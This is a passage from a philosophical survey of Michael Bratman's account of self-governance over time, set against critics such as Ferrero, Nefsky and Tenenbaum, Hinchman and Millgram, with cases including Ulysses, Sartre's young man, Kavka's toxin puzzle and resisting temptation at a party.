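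Other critics doubt that people have the kind of unity that could give policies their authority. In *The Structures of Temporally Extended Agents* (2022), Ferrero argues that mere continuity can't give a person's earlier and later selves a shared standpoint. The unity that could do so, he thinks, arises only together with that standpoint. If he is right, Bratman can't first establish what makes Ruth one person and then use it to determine which attitudes speak for her. Hinchman denies that people are under a "metaphysical imperative" to maintain their identity through time. Millgram argues that human agency is segmented rather than unified, which Bratman has called a deep challenge.

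Lockean theories of identity are controversial, as Franklin notes. Someone who thinks a person is a living animal, and lasts as long as the animal does, will not expect policies to have any special connection with identity. More recently, Bratman says only that plans produce connections "in the spirit of" Lockean theories. One could accept that such connections unify a person's agency without thinking that her survival depends on them.

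### Reasons, and autonomy without policies

Wallace's *Reasons, Policies, and the Real Self* (2014) takes up the relation between policies and reasons, which raises a different difficulty. Suppose Ruth comes to believe that her anger is usually good evidence that someone has behaved badly, and that she ought to give it some weight after all, but she keeps to her old policy out of habit. Her new judgement seems to speak for her, and the policy seems to be a leftover, like the divorced man's aversion in Watson's example. This suggests that the policy had authority only while she thought she had good reason for it, or at least no good reason against it.

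A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a related point about the parent who values her own child's welfare above that of two other children. If she believes that the welfare of the other two is objectively more important, the reviewer asks, why isn't it irrational of her to keep a policy of giving her own child's welfare more weight? Bratman's view is more plausible where judgement leaves a question open. If Ruth thinks it would be reasonable either to ignore her anger or to give it a little weight, we can learn where she stands from her policy but not from her judgement. But when policy and judgement conflict, it is hard to see why the policy should take priority, especially as Bratman himself connects self-governance with responsiveness to reasons.

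De Mello Ribeiro (2022) explains in *Bratman, Autonomy, and Self-Governance* that Bratman bases autonomy on agency over time, which self-governing policies sustain. But people also seem able to govern themselves without such policies. A man might give up a good job to nurse a friend without ever having settled how much weight friendship should have in his decisions. If he knows what he is doing and has no doubts about it, it would be odd to deny that he governs himself. Franklin thinks autonomous action without such policies is possible, though some people have told him they find it impossible.

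Bratman can reply in two ways. First, he has extended his account to what he calls quasi-policies, such as an ideal of citizenship. Someone with this ideal gives weight to desires that promote it and discounts desires that go against it, but she has not formed an intention to do so. Acting against the ideal would not involve the strong inconsistency of acting against an intention. The man who nurses his friend may have an ideal of friendship that works in this way. Second, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Bratman is open to the idea that other psychological structures can play the same role as policies. With this reply he concedes that people can be autonomous without self-governing policies, which is only a small problem for him if he aims to show one way in which a person can govern herself. But then we can't infer that someone lacks autonomy just because she has no policy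 about what to weigh.

### Disposition, function or track record

Bratman appeals to what policies do over time in order to explain how a person can govern herself at a time. It isn't obvious how much of her past or future her autonomy this morning then depends on. His claim that self-governing policies tie a life together has at least three readings:

- On a dispositional reading, Ruth's policy speaks for her if it is now apt to organise her later thought and action.
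- On a functional reading, it speaks for her if organising thought and action over time is its function, whether or not it will succeed.
- On a track-record reading, it speaks for her only if it has actually organised her thought and action over some period.

Suppose Ruth had adopted her policy this morning. It would have no track record yet, but it could still have the disposition and the function. If an illness were going to wipe it from her memory within minutes, it would hardly have the disposition to organise her future, but it would still have that function, just as a failing heart still has the function of pumping blood. A fear of lifts may determine where someone lives and works for decades, so it can have both the disposition and the track record, but organising the person's life is not its function.

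Only the track-record reading is cross-temporal. The dispositional reading is a time-slice account, because two people with the same psychology at a moment have policies with the same dispositions at that moment. The functional reading is also a time-slice account if a policy has its function simply because of the kind of mental state it is. On some theories, a thing's function depends on what earlier things of its kind did, so that hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping helped our ancestors survive. Such a theory would make the past relevant to a policy's function, but the relevant past would be that of intentions in general, not Ruth's last two years.

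Ines and Carla are in the same state this morning after very different years. Carla's plan to become a nurse has the same dispositions and function as Ines's, but it refers back to a year of steady commitment that never happened, so one of the connections that Bratman describes is missing. A plan can still have the function of connecting a person with her past when it fails to do so. So on the first two readings, this failure doesn't make Carla any less autonomous this morning than Ines, though it can on the track-record reading.

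The texts mostly support the functional reading. Bratman explains the authority of policies by the role of intentions in our psychology, and in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* he writes of the "functional roles" of plans. There he also borrows Sydney Shoemaker's idea that the psychological continuity in Lockean theories is the "playing out over time of the functional natures" of mental states. Bratman considers the argument that uses this idea inconclusive, but he doubts exactly what the function of plans is, not whether functions are what matter. The functional reading also suits his purposes better than the dispositional one, which would treat a lasting phobia and a policy as equal sources of unity.

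Ferrero's summary, in which plan states "help constitute and support" the agent's persistence, is some evidence for the track-record reading, since it could describe what those states have actually done. But Bratman says that someone who changes his mind between two options he can't rank may govern himself at the time of each decision, even though the later decision has not organised anything yet. This counts against a strict track-record reading, but not decisively, since each decision expresses a value that the person may have held for years.

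If the functional reading is right, Bratman's account of self-governance at a time is a time-slice account, or nearly one, since he allows that the "time" may be a short interval. Bob could then govern himself on the morning after his operation if the neuroscientists had given him suitable policies along with his new desires, however poorly they fitted his earlier life. The account becomes cross-temporal only when Bratman turns to self-governance over a longer stretch of activity, which requires that the connections between earlier and later plans actually hold.

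## What self-governance over a stretch of time requires

Planting an orchard or training as a surgeon takes years and many separate decisions. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, from his 2018 collection, Bratman asks what is required to govern oneself throughout such an activity. He starts from the idea that the person must govern herself at the relevant times during it.

### Ulysses at the mast

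Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens and still get home. He knows that their song will make him want to steer towards them, which would wreck his ship, so he tells his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his orders until they have passed the island. The plan works. Bratman counts this as successful self-management over time but not as self-governance over time, because Ulysses does not govern himself while the ropes hold him.

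Bratman contrasts this requirement with a norm of rational planning, under which it is irrational to plan to do something on Friday if you think that doing it then will be irrational. We can criticise a planner who violates that norm. The requirement on self-governance is instead a "metaphysical constraint", part of what governing oneself over time is. So Ulysses is right to ask for the ropes, even though he does not govern himself all the way home.

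Ferrero similarly distinguishes activities that a person continues because she still approves of the whole from activities in which she has to force or cajole her later self. He puts side bets in the second group, along with the mast. This is stricter than Bratman's first requirement, since someone who has bet a friend £100 that she will finish her thesis can still decide each morning whether to work on it, and a coherent standpoint may guide her decision.

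The "times" at which a person has to govern herself can be short intervals. Bratman tentatively suggests intervals in which her basic concerns and plans stay the same, she doesn't reconsider any relevant plan, and no plan of action sets out different stages. Walking to the front door might fit within such an interval, but moving house would not, because the packing has to come before the loading. He adds that someone can fail to act on her standpoint during such an interval even if we can't identify the moment she failed.

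Ulysses' hour at the mast is more sensibly read as a lapse that counts against any stretch of time that includes it, and he may still have governed himself before and after it on his ten-year voyage. Bratman treats a related case in the same way. Agnes Callard and Jennifer Morton pointed out to him that a lapse can lead to changes that later support self-governance. Suppose a man joins a choir out of jealousy, against everything he stands for, and then comes to love singing and arranges his week around it. On Bratman's view, his self-governance as a singer begins after the jealous act, although we might date it from that act as a courtesy.

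### Connections between plans

A person could meet this first requirement at every moment and still not govern the activity as a whole. Ferrero contrasts building a house with following a trail of breadcrumbs. Someone on the trail may have a good reason for each step and take it wholeheartedly, without knowing where she is going or how the steps fit together.

According to Bratman, the builder has the connections typical of planned activity, and the trail-follower lacks them. When the builder lays the foundations in March, her plan refers to the walls she will put up in May, and in May she understands her bricklaying as a continuation of what she began in March. Her intention to build the house persists in between, and the sub-plans she adds, such as one for the windows, fit one another and the work she has already done. Bratman proposes, in what he calls the plan-theoretic model, that connections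 of this kind also link the moments of self-governance when someone governs herself over time.

These connections must actually hold, so a builder who forgets her plan in April and starts on a boat has not governed herself in building a house from March to May. A person's standpoint includes her plans as well as her policies about what to give weight to, so changing a plan changes her standpoint to some extent.

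### Sartre's young man

Sartre described a young man in occupied France who had to choose between staying with his mother and leaving to fight with the Free French. In the version Bratman discusses, which he traces to John Broome, the young man decides at t1 to stay. Later, at t2, he reconsiders and decides to fight, though he has learned nothing new. At both times he thinks the two options serve values he cannot compare, so neither outweighs the other.

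Bratman accepts that the young man governs himself at both t1 and t2. Each decision fits one of his basic values, and none of his beliefs count against acting on it. But shuffling from one decision to the other breaks the connections between his plans. If he had stayed with his mother, he would have governed himself just as well at t2 and kept those connections.

The complaint would not apply if his mother had died or had begged him to go, because he would then have had a new reason to leave. Staying only out of loyalty to his earlier decision would hardly have been self-governance. Bratman also grants Sartre that a new project sometimes replaces an old one, and limits his own claim about shuffling to changes of plan that the person could have avoided without acting against where she now stands.

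### The law student and matters of degree

Even the young man may keep to a general plan throughout, such as a plan to honour his duties of loyalty. Bratman gives a less dramatic example of continuity at one level of planning but not at another. A student plans to take a law degree and specialise in criminal law. She later switches to tort law, which deals with civil wrongs such as negligence, but keeps her plan to get the degree. This larger plan still connects her first year with her third, which supports her self-governance over those years despite the break in her sub-plans.

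How much the break matters depends on why she switched. If she found out that she can't bear criminal trials and now has conclusive reason to change, persisting with criminal law would be stubborn, and she would not have governed herself better by persisting. But suppose she couldn't rank the two subjects and drifted from one to the other. She could then have continued with criminal law while governing herself at each moment, so the switch reduces how far she governs herself over time.

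Under this rule, shuffling between plans can't be excused just because a vaguer plan survives. Almost every change of plan leaves one in place, even if it is only to do something useful with one's life. Carla, who spent a year alternating between nursing and carpentry, may have had that plan all along. But she could have kept to either one, so the avoidable breaks in her more specific plans still count against her. The rule lets us say that a student who drifts between specialisms governs herself less than she would have by sticking to one, but it gives us no way to compare her with someone who keeps every sub-plan for two years and then abandons the degree.

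### Whether intentions settle questions that reasons leave open

Bratman first argued for the importance of these connections from the function of intentions. In the 2018 essay, he sets the argument out in two premises and a conclusion:

1. Prior intentions and plans have the function of settling practical questions in a way that supports the connections typical of planned activity.
2. The connections involved in a planning agent's self-governance over time consist in her plans performing their functions as time passes.
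3. So those connections are the ones typical of planned activity.

The weak point is the first premise. Perhaps intentions have the more modest function of supporting such connections only as long as the person thinks the reasons strongly favour her plan. The young man never thought this about his plan, so if this is what intentions are for, nothing has malfunctioned when he leaves for the war.

Bratman credits the challenge to Ferrero (2012). In *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality*, Ferrero notes that forming an intention often breaks a tie. If someone chooses one of two equally good flats, then measures its windows and buys curtains to fit, she now has an ordinary reason to take that flat over the other. In other cases the tie survives, because the intention had no effects or because they were too small. Ferrero argues that the intention then no longer settles the matter rationally,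 even if it keeps some psychological influence. Since the person has adequate grounds for whichever option she intends, he finds nothing irrational in switching and denies that it necessarily threatens her self-governance.

A person who switches between tied options may waste what she has already put into the first. If that loss matters enough to make continuing better, the options are no longer tied, and if it doesn't, Ferrero thinks that sticking to the plan because of it is the sunk-cost fallacy. He accepts that a person who shuffles all the time will use her time and energy badly, and that this might eventually threaten her self-governance. That can justify a general policy against shuffling, with exceptions, without making any particular switch a failure.

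Altner (2021), in *A counterfactual account of diachronic structural rationality*, takes the opposite side on whether intentions can settle such questions. He starts from the case of Goetz, whom Bas van Fraassen described as resolving by an act of will what he could not resolve by moral argument. Altner argues that we could not explain how an act of will resolves anything if rationality concerned only how a person's attitudes fit together at each moment. He proposes that a person should reconsider an intention in light of new information if and only if that information would have made a difference to her overall assessment when she first deliberated. The young man should therefore reconsider if he hears that his mother is moving in with her sister, but not simply because another week has passed.

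This captures what seems wrong with shuffling better than an appeal to efficiency does, since one pointless switch between staying with a mother and going to war looks bad even if it wastes very little. But Altner relies on the idea that the original deliberation explains why someone ought to stick to her intention, and he says he has no direct argument for it. His account is also about rationality, not self-governance, and the young man could meet every requirement of reason and still have less control over the course of his own life.

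Bratman says the argument from function is not conclusive. To answer the challenge, he needs to explain, without assuming that intentions have the wider function, what the young man loses. He looks for this explanation in the ways people act together.

### Acting together with oneself

Some philosophers have suggested that people make bargains with their later selves. Edward McClennen, for example, wanted a theory of what would make such a bargain fair. Bratman objects that each party to a bargain must be able to respond to what the other does, and the earlier self is gone by the time the later self keeps or breaks the agreement. He instead compares carrying out a plan to a shared activity, such as singing a duet. He claims only that a planner's attitudes at different times are related much as the attitudes of people acting together are, not that a person literally consists of several agents.

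Suppose Jo and Sam are cooking dinner together. On Bratman's theory, this differs from two strangers using the same kitchen because Jo and Sam share an intention, which consists of suitably related intentions and beliefs that each of them has. Now suppose Maya has a job interview this evening (a case adapted from Bratman's own). She expects little time to think there, so in the afternoon, at t1, she decides how to answer the likely question about her year out of work. She will mention her illness briefly and then describe the course she took while recovering. At t2 the question comes up and she answers it as planned, choosing her exact words as she speaks. Bratman's five conditions of shared intention apply to the two cases as follows.

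| Condition | Jo and Sam | Maya at t1 and t2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interlocking intentions | Each intends that they cook dinner partly by way of the other's intention to do so, so neither plans to trick or force the other | At t1 she intends to give the answer by way of the intention she will have at t2. At t2 she intends to give it as a way of following through |
| Responsiveness and fit | Each intends to adjust to the other, so that Jo's starter and Sam's main course don't need the oven at once | At t1 she intends her later choice of words to fit what she has worked out so far. At t2 she intends to make it fit |
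| Interdependence | Each correctly believes that neither of them would keep the intention if the other gave it up | At t1 her intention depends on her expecting to keep it. At t2 she may know that she wouldn't have it if she hadn't formed it earlier |
| Expected success | Each believes that they will cook dinner if both keep their intentions | At both times she believes that she will give the answer if she keeps her intention |
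| Openness | All of this is out in the open between them | At each stage she can tell that things are on course and can reasonably expect them to stay that way |

Maya need not think any of this explicitly, since Bratman allows the intentions in both columns to be implicit. He offers the conditions as sufficient for a strong form of shared agency, not necessary for every form. The comparison applies only if events go roughly as she expected. If the interviewer never asks about the year out, Maya does nothing wrong by dropping her answer.

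The parallel is only partial because time runs one way. Jo can change Sam's mind about the main course while Sam changes hers about the starter. But Maya's thoughts in the afternoon affect her thoughts in the evening, and not the reverse. In the afternoon, only her expectation of what she will think in the evening can affect her. The difference is clearest in the condition of interdependence, where Bratman claims only a partial match.

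He also points to shared activities with the same one-way influence. The masons who finished a medieval cathedral could not affect the decisions of those who had laid its foundations generations earlier. If we accept that they all built the cathedral together, one-way influence does not rule out acting together. A sceptic may think that the later masons just finished a job that other people had left them.

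If the comparison works, we can use it to describe what the young man loses. Suppose two friends agree to spend Saturday at the coast, and on the day one goes to the mountains instead. Each may have had a good enough reason for going where she went, but they haven't spent the day together. The young man at t2 stands in a similar relation to himself at t1. Bratman thinks this also helps explain why self-governance over time matters to people, and he regards it as the deeper support for the plan-theoretic model that the argument from function could not provide.

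### One agent with one point of view

In *Extended Agency and the Problem of Diachronic Autonomy*, Nefsky and Tenenbaum object that the comparison fails because the young man is one person. Two people who reach different conclusions from the same reasons may lack a shared point of view, but his point of view throughout is that both options have enough to be said for them, and both of his decisions express it.

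Nefsky and Tenenbaum describe a shopper who thinks a red and a blue shirt equally good. She asks for the red one, then the blue, then the red again, and settles on the blue. She is indecisive, but a single view, that the shirts are equally good, guides her throughout. They think it would make no real difference if she reserved the red shirt, went for lunch and came back for the blue one.

They are surely right about the shirts. But the example is persuasive partly because nothing else in the shopper's life depends on her plan to buy the red one. By t2 the young man may have turned down work in another town and taught himself to manage his mother's medicines. Buying curtains breaks the tie in favour of the flat, but these steps may not break his, because his options can't be compared. Bratman takes from Joseph Raz the point that someone can have a further reason for one such option and still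 be unable to rank the two. So a plan may organise much of someone's life while the choice behind it remains as open as before. If the young man leaves then for no new reason, he undoes months of his own work, and it is much harder to believe that he governed himself over those months as well as he would have by staying.

Whether he has kept a single standpoint depends on what a standpoint includes. His evaluations have not changed. On Bratman's view, however, his standpoint also includes his plans, and he has reversed the most important one without a reason. Nefsky and Tenenbaum's objection therefore depends on the assumption that a person's standpoint is determined by what they think there is reason to do.

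They also doubt that one person has anything the conditions of shared intention could apply to. Maya may keep a single intention from the afternoon to the evening, and a single intention has nothing to interlock with. Bratman comes close to conceding this when he describes her intention as persisting and issuing in an updated one. But the objection weakens the comparison with shared intention more than it weakens the model. The young man gave up an intention he could have kept, whether or not keeping it would have resembled cooking dinner with a friend. Without the comparison, Bratman lacks an explanation of why giving it up should matter.

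In *On self-governance over time*, Tenenbaum (2021) grants that self-governance at a time can help justify rational norms such as means-end coherence, but he questions whether any notion of self-governance over time could do the same for norms of stability. Someone could share that doubt and still accept Bratman's account of what self-governance over time is.

### The four parts of the model

Bratman's finished model describes a robust form of self-governance over time, and it has four parts:

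1. The person is engaged in a planned activity that takes time. Her plan also determines which period matters, and this often extends to how she will later look back on what she did.
2. She governs herself at the relevant times during the activity.
3. Her plans and policies at those times have the connections typical of planned activity, and these resemble the connections between people who act together.
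4. Her standpoint at those times includes, among her other concerns, a concern to govern herself over time.

The fourth part is Bratman's answer to cases of temptation, in which a person's present judgement opposes her earlier plan. Ulysses lacks the second part while the Sirens sing, and the young man lacks the third because he shuffles.

### A single act or a stretch of activity

The young man's decision to leave can still be autonomous, because he governs himself when he makes it. He falls short of self-governance only over the longer period that includes both decisions. Bratman likewise says that someone who decisively rejects her earlier plan because of other concerns can lose self-governance over time without losing it at that moment. He thinks the question of self-governance over time doesn't clearly arise for a spontaneous act such as scratching an itch.

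One could therefore combine a time-slice account of single acts with Bratman's account of longer activities. On the combined view, Carla goes to today's lecture as autonomously as Ines does, but only Ines governed herself over the year.

Nefsky and Tenenbaum think that even this addition is unnecessary. If someone decides at breakfast to have an avocado burrito for lunch, and buys one at noon, she acts autonomously because she is carrying out her own decision. In their view, the conditions for autonomy are the same as when she decides and acts at once. They may well be right about the burrito. But Carla also decided to do each thing she did that year, and it doesn't follow that she governed her year.

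The division between acts and stretches of activity isn't sharp, however. As Nefsky and Tenenbaum point out, a person's judgements take time to guide what she does, so even an act she performs as soon as she has decided on it depends on how her attitudes at slightly different times are related. Many acts also take years, such as getting a law degree, and we can ask whether a student did this autonomously. A time-slice account has the same trouble with this question as with Carla's year, because it leaves out how the student's days were connected. Bratman's model is therefore a rival to a time-slice account of long acts like this one, though it may add nothing to a time-slice account of short ones like buying lunch.

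## When keeping to an earlier plan counts as self-governance

Ulysses gets past the Sirens because his crew has tied him up. Most people who resist temptation rely only on an earlier decision. We usually admire their self-control, but it is surprisingly hard to explain how sticking to that decision can be a way of governing themselves.

### One glass or several

Bratman gives the example of someone, whom we can call Nora, who is going to a party tonight. This morning she thinks it would be bad to drink heavily, given what matters to her, and she resolves to have one glass. She knows that at the party she will come to think it better to drink more, but that she will later change her mind back and regret any heavy drinking.

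At the party she finishes her glass. If she stops there, she acts against what she now thinks best, so she seems to fail to govern herself at that moment. If she keeps drinking, she acts on her present evaluation but breaks the connection between her morning plan and what she does in the evening. Either way she seems to fall short of self-governance over time, yet most people would call stopping a clear example of it.

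Nora's judgement has changed and now conflicts with her plan, so her problem is not ordinary weakness of will. In an ordinary case, a man takes a third drink while thinking that he shouldn't. His plan and his present judgement agree, so he could solve his problem by stopping.

### Bets, distraction and second opinions

Nora could have prepared for the evening by promising to drive two friends home. Bratman counts such arrangements, along with side bets, as "snowball effects", in which something a person does after making a plan gives her a new reason to keep to it. At the party she would think it better to stop drinking, because her friends need a sober driver. But this removes the conflict instead of explaining how she could govern herself in spite of it. Nefsky and Tenenbaum add that people who make such arrangements may not be acting on their original decision at all. Someone who gives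 away all her ice cream so that she will have fruit for dessert later eats the fruit because ice cream is now too much trouble to get. She acts on a new intention, formed by comparing options that she changed earlier.

Nora could also refuse to reconsider. Richard Holton defends this strategy, and it is often sensible, since reconsidering takes effort and people under temptation may think badly. Nefsky and Tenenbaum imagine someone who has promised her aunt a quilt and chants "quilt for auntie!" to avoid considering her cousin's invitation to a karaoke bar. But people often do reconsider. If a friend asks Nora why she has stopped, she may think it through and conclude that another drink would be better. According to Nefsky and Tenenbaum, even Holton does not think it would then be rational for her to act on the resolution.

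Nora could also treat her opinions at other times as evidence. This morning she was against drinking heavily and tomorrow she will be against it again, so perhaps tonight's opinion is the mistake. Bratman replies that tonight she thinks the other two opinions are mistaken, and he sees no reason why she should want her opinions to match over time for its own sake. But if Nora knows that wine and cheerful company distort her judgement, she has ordinary evidence against what she thinks tonight. Bratman's other objection is better. Nora could reason in the same way if she had made no resolution, so this reasoning cannot explain what difference the resolution makes. It also doesn't help someone who is shuffling between options she can't rank, because her evaluation hasn't changed.

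### Caring about governing oneself over time

We normally have good reason to take a person's evaluation as showing where she stands. If Nora's resolution shows where she stands at the party instead, we need to explain why it overrides her evaluation. Bratman once defended a version of the view that the resolution does take priority, but he now thinks that his arguments for it cover too few cases.

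He looks for the explanation in a further element of her standpoint, an end, by which he means roughly something that a person cares about for its own sake. Ends differ from intentions partly because someone can have ends that she knows she can't achieve together, such as living near her parents and living abroad.

Nora might value being steadfast, as Jordan Howard Sobel suggested, but Bratman thinks that this alone would be a concern for mental tidiness. Thomas Kelly argued that it can be sensible to want to keep one's past efforts from having been in vain. That could motivate someone who has already made sacrifices for a plan, but Nora has only made a decision. Bratman proposes instead that she aims to govern her own life over time. Keeping her plans connected is part of this, but he thinks that self-governance, unlike tidiness, is plausibly worth wanting.

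His solution then works as follows:

1. Nora's resolution begins a planned activity that lasts through the party.
2. Stopping at one glass would preserve the connections between her plans, so her end of governing herself over time could count in favour of stopping.
3. It does count only if stopping would also be self-governed at the time. To find out, we add the support that the end would give to everything else in her standpoint, and see whether the whole then favours stopping.
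4. If it does, her standpoint now favours stopping.
5. Her evaluation shifts as well, because she evaluates her options in the light of what matters to her, and her standpoint shapes what matters to her. She now thinks it better to stop.

Some crude numbers, which are not Bratman's, illustrate the third step. Suppose Nora's concerns, apart from this end, give 10 points to drinking more and 7 to stopping. If the end would add 5 points to stopping, the total is 12 against 10, so the condition holds and she can stop without acting against her standpoint. If it would add only 2, the total is 9 against 10, so the condition fails and the end does not apply. Drinking more would then be self-governed at the time, though not over the whole day. Bratman accepts that other ends sometimes outweigh this one.

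The end has to be conditional because an unconditional desire for as much self-governance as possible would count against taking a nap. It is also reflexive, in that the standpoint in the condition includes the end itself. We can settle whether the condition holds by supposing that the end counts and seeing what follows, as in the sums above. This works even though the condition looks circular, because the end supports stopping only if stopping would be self-governed, and in Nora's case stopping would be self-governed only with the end's support.

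A related worry is that Nora seems to create a reason for an act just by deciding on it, which philosophers call bootstrapping. In his replies to Andreou, Tenenbaum and Velleman, Bratman (2021) denies that his appeal to the end of governing oneself over time must lead to unacceptable bootstrapping. The best defence is that the decision matters only because Nora already cares about governing herself over time, and that her other concerns can still outweigh it.

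Nefsky and Tenenbaum hold that someone who acts on an old decision after changing her evaluation is at best akratic (acting against her own better judgement) and so not autonomous. Bratman can agree, because on his solution Nora's evaluation changes back. The drawback is that his solution vindicates only some willpower. If Nora forces herself to stop while still convinced that another drink would be better all things considered, she has managed herself successfully, as Ulysses did, but has not governed herself.

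### The toxin case

If caring about self-governance can make it reasonable to keep a resolution, it might also make it reasonable to carry out a pointless plan. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle tests this possibility. As Hinchman retells it, a billionaire with a reliable detector of intentions offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you quite ill for a day or two but do no lasting harm. The money will arrive in the morning, and the billionaire doesn't care whether you drink. He rules out side bets and machines that would force you to drink.

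Kavka thought you couldn't form the intention to drink the toxin, because you can foresee that you will have no reason to drink it. Bratman supposes that you have somehow formed the intention and received the money. At noon, drinking would connect what you do with what you planned, just as stopping at one glass would for Nora. So your end of governing yourself over time seems to support drinking the toxin, and if you cared enough about that end, drinking would count as self-governance, which Bratman finds unacceptable.

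He can't just answer that avoiding illness matters more to you than governing yourself over time. He has allowed that self-governance over time can outweigh Nora's wish for more wine, and he has no principled reason to say that it could never outweigh a day of sickness. Instead, he considers how each person would later look back on her choice.

| | If you keep to the plan | If you drop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
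| One glass at the party | You don't regret it later | You regret it later |
| Drinking the toxin | You regret it later | You don't regret it later |

Later attitudes matter because, on Bratman's model, the period a plan covers often includes the time when the person will look back on what she did. He calls the final point of this period "plan's end". Nora's project of resisting temptation includes the next morning, when she will be glad she stopped. By stopping, she acts in line with both her earlier plan and her later attitude. Someone who drinks the toxin acts in line with last night's intention but not with her later attitude, so the connections don't hold for the whole period.

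Bratman considers only regret based on what the person believed about the facts when she acted. Suppose Nora stops at one glass, goes home early and misses meeting someone who would have offered her a job. She may regret that, but her regret does not count against her choice, since she couldn't have known.

It isn't always clear when a plan ends. Holton pointed out that some plans, such as staying healthy, have no conclusion. Even the toxin plan could be said to end when the money arrives, but Bratman needs it to extend past the drinking. Hinchman suggests defining a plan's end as the point after which the person will not change her attitude to what she did. This makes the end depend less on how we describe the plan, but gives more authority to whatever attitude she happens to end up with.

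### Regret that ought not to matter

Hinchman agrees that people steady their intentions by thinking about how they will look back on them, but he denies that regret matters just because a person expects it. Suppose you are about to join a cult that will make you hate your parents, and you intend to spend a week beforehand showing them how much you love them. You expect to regret that week for the rest of your life. Judged only by expected regret, the visit would be like drinking the toxin, yet the regret you expect gives you no reason to cancel it.

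Hinchman is criticizing Bratman's work before 2014, but the example also causes trouble for the later model. Bratman could say that the visit ends before the cult changes you, so your later hatred falls outside the plan. This doesn't quite work, because part of your aim is for your parents to remember the week later and understand that the change is not their fault. A better reply is that your future hatred will have no suitable connection with your present concerns. Nora's relief tomorrow, by contrast, will express the concerns that led her to make the resolution.

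Hinchman's own solution is that a person who forms an intention projects a future perspective, which need not be the one she expects to have. From that perspective, she must not regret having trusted her intention. He calls such regret "trust-regret", typically expressed as "What on earth was I thinking?" Only fair regret counts. Someone who expects to grow bitter like her parents and blame her younger self for everything can still make plans, because this would be self-recrimination and not fair regret.

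Hinchman explains the stability of intentions by self-trust and the accountability to oneself that comes with it. A person who forms an intention claims that the later action will be her own and holds herself accountable for it in advance. On this view, she can make that claim even if it is false. Hinchman's planning addict, for example, is at his dealer's door, afraid to knock. As long as he still intends to buy drugs, it would be irrational for him to run away out of fear. His plan is therefore stable, although the action would not be fully attributable to him.

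This may well be right about the stability of intentions, but it means stability is not enough for self-governance. The addict can project a future in which he won't regret buying drugs "just one more time", and Nora could tell herself something similar about a second bottle. So Hinchman's projections give a good reason not to treat a forecast of regret as decisive, but they don't replace Bratman's account of which choices are self-governed.

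### Taking orders from an earlier self

Other philosophers have found a puzzle even where there is no temptation. Someone decides at breakfast what to have for lunch and eats it at noon. If she doesn't reconsider, her earlier self seems to control what she does, but if she always reconsiders, she can't decide anything in advance. David Velleman, Sarah Paul and Luca Ferrero have each argued that a decision must therefore create some kind of reason to carry it out later.

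Nefsky and Tenenbaum raise this puzzle in order to dissolve it. They argue that nobody is taking orders, because the person who decided is also the person who acts. The puzzle seems real only if we think of her as one lasting agent when she decides and as two agents when she acts. They also deny that rational pressure would solve the puzzle. Suppose your neighbour scatters his dirty laundry around your house and blocks the exits on a day when you plan to clean thoroughly. You can't finish cleaning while his clothes are on the floor, so rationality now requires you either to wash them or to give up your plan, but he has still manipulated you.

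They are right about lunch, and Bratman does not offer his theory as a solution to this puzzle. But their answer doesn't settle what Nora should do at the party. Her morning resolution and her present evaluation are both her own, and that doesn't determine which she should follow.

Nefsky and Tenenbaum direct another argument at Velleman and Paul, but it still bears on Bratman's solution. If someone decided on a burrito because it would be delicious, she should eat it for that reason, and not to protect her autonomy. Similarly, Nora resolved to have one glass because heavy drinking would harm things that matter to her, but on Bratman's account she stops partly because she cares about governing herself over time. Bratman can reply that by the evening her original reasons no longer seem sufficient to her. Without some further consideration, she could stop only by acting against her evaluation,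 and Nefsky and Tenenbaum deny that this would be autonomous. They could consistently accept that Nora can no longer stop autonomously once she has reconsidered and changed her mind, but they would then have to give up the common view of willpower that Bratman is trying to save.

### People who don't care about self-governance

Tenenbaum doubts that self-governance over time can justify norms of stability. Bratman replies that it does support the basic norms of planning. One way to press the doubt is to ask about people who do not have self-governance over time as an end. If abandoning a plan for no reason is irrational, it should be irrational for them too.

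Elijah Millgram suspects there are many such people. In his review of Bratman's 2018 collection, he points out that readers of romance novels yearn to be swept away by uncontrollable passions, that people have children even though children make planning hard, and that mobile phones have accustomed people to rearranging their days by the minute. He also mentions a battalion commander who acts on orders. If the commander adopts a goal but ignores the necessary means, he seems to make the same mistake as someone who does this while running her own life, so the explanation of the mistake shouldn't depend on an interest in running one's own life.

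Some of this evidence is weak. *Segmented Agency* (Millgram 2013) argues that people often enjoy fantasies about things they don't want, such as the leaps between buildings in a Bond film. The same may be true of romance readers. Having children can also be a long-term plan, even if it ruins many smaller ones. The commander is a better example, and gives us good reason to doubt that having self-governance as an end explains why everyone ought to be consistent about means and ends.

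But whether someone is irrational to drop a plan is a different question from whether she governs herself less by dropping it, so Bratman could be right about the second even if he is wrong about the first. His account of temptation is more vulnerable, because there the end of governing oneself over time helps to explain autonomy itself. If Nora does not care about that end, then on his account she has no way to stop autonomously once she has changed her mind.

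*Guard against temptation (2021)* instead proposes that Nora can reason as a kind of team made up of herself at different times. She then asks what she should do as a person over time, not only what she should do tonight. But the paper accepts that resisting and giving in can each be instrumentally rational, depending on whether she identifies with the person over time or with herself tonight. To show that she ought to resist, it looks for a reason that does not depend on what serves her goals. So this approach, too, needs something more than Nora's goals and her resolution.

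### Lives in segments

Millgram's objection in *Segmented Agency* concerns larger changes than a shift of opinion at a party. He describes human beings as "serial hyperspecializers". They learn the standards of a niche, such as an academic profession, live by them for some years, and then often have to move to a niche with quite different standards. Plans and policies work well inside a niche because it is fairly stable, but they are much less useful for moving between niches, since nobody can have a well-considered policy for circumstances she could not have imagined.

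Millgram's main example is a Jewish philosophy professor in Germany in the 1930s. His policies are to follow his old supervisor's advice, to ignore outlandish rumours when making important choices, and to keep politics out of career decisions. Following these policies now would mean staying. If he drops them and flees, he is thinking for himself, but without guidance from any of his policies. Millgram uses the example against Bratman's earlier theory, on which policies about what to give weight to represent the agent's own standpoint. Bratman allowed that people can revise such policies, but Millgram replies that the theory lets them do so only in the light of other policies that they keep. The theory therefore can't explain how someone could autonomously recognise that she had been "wrong all the way down".

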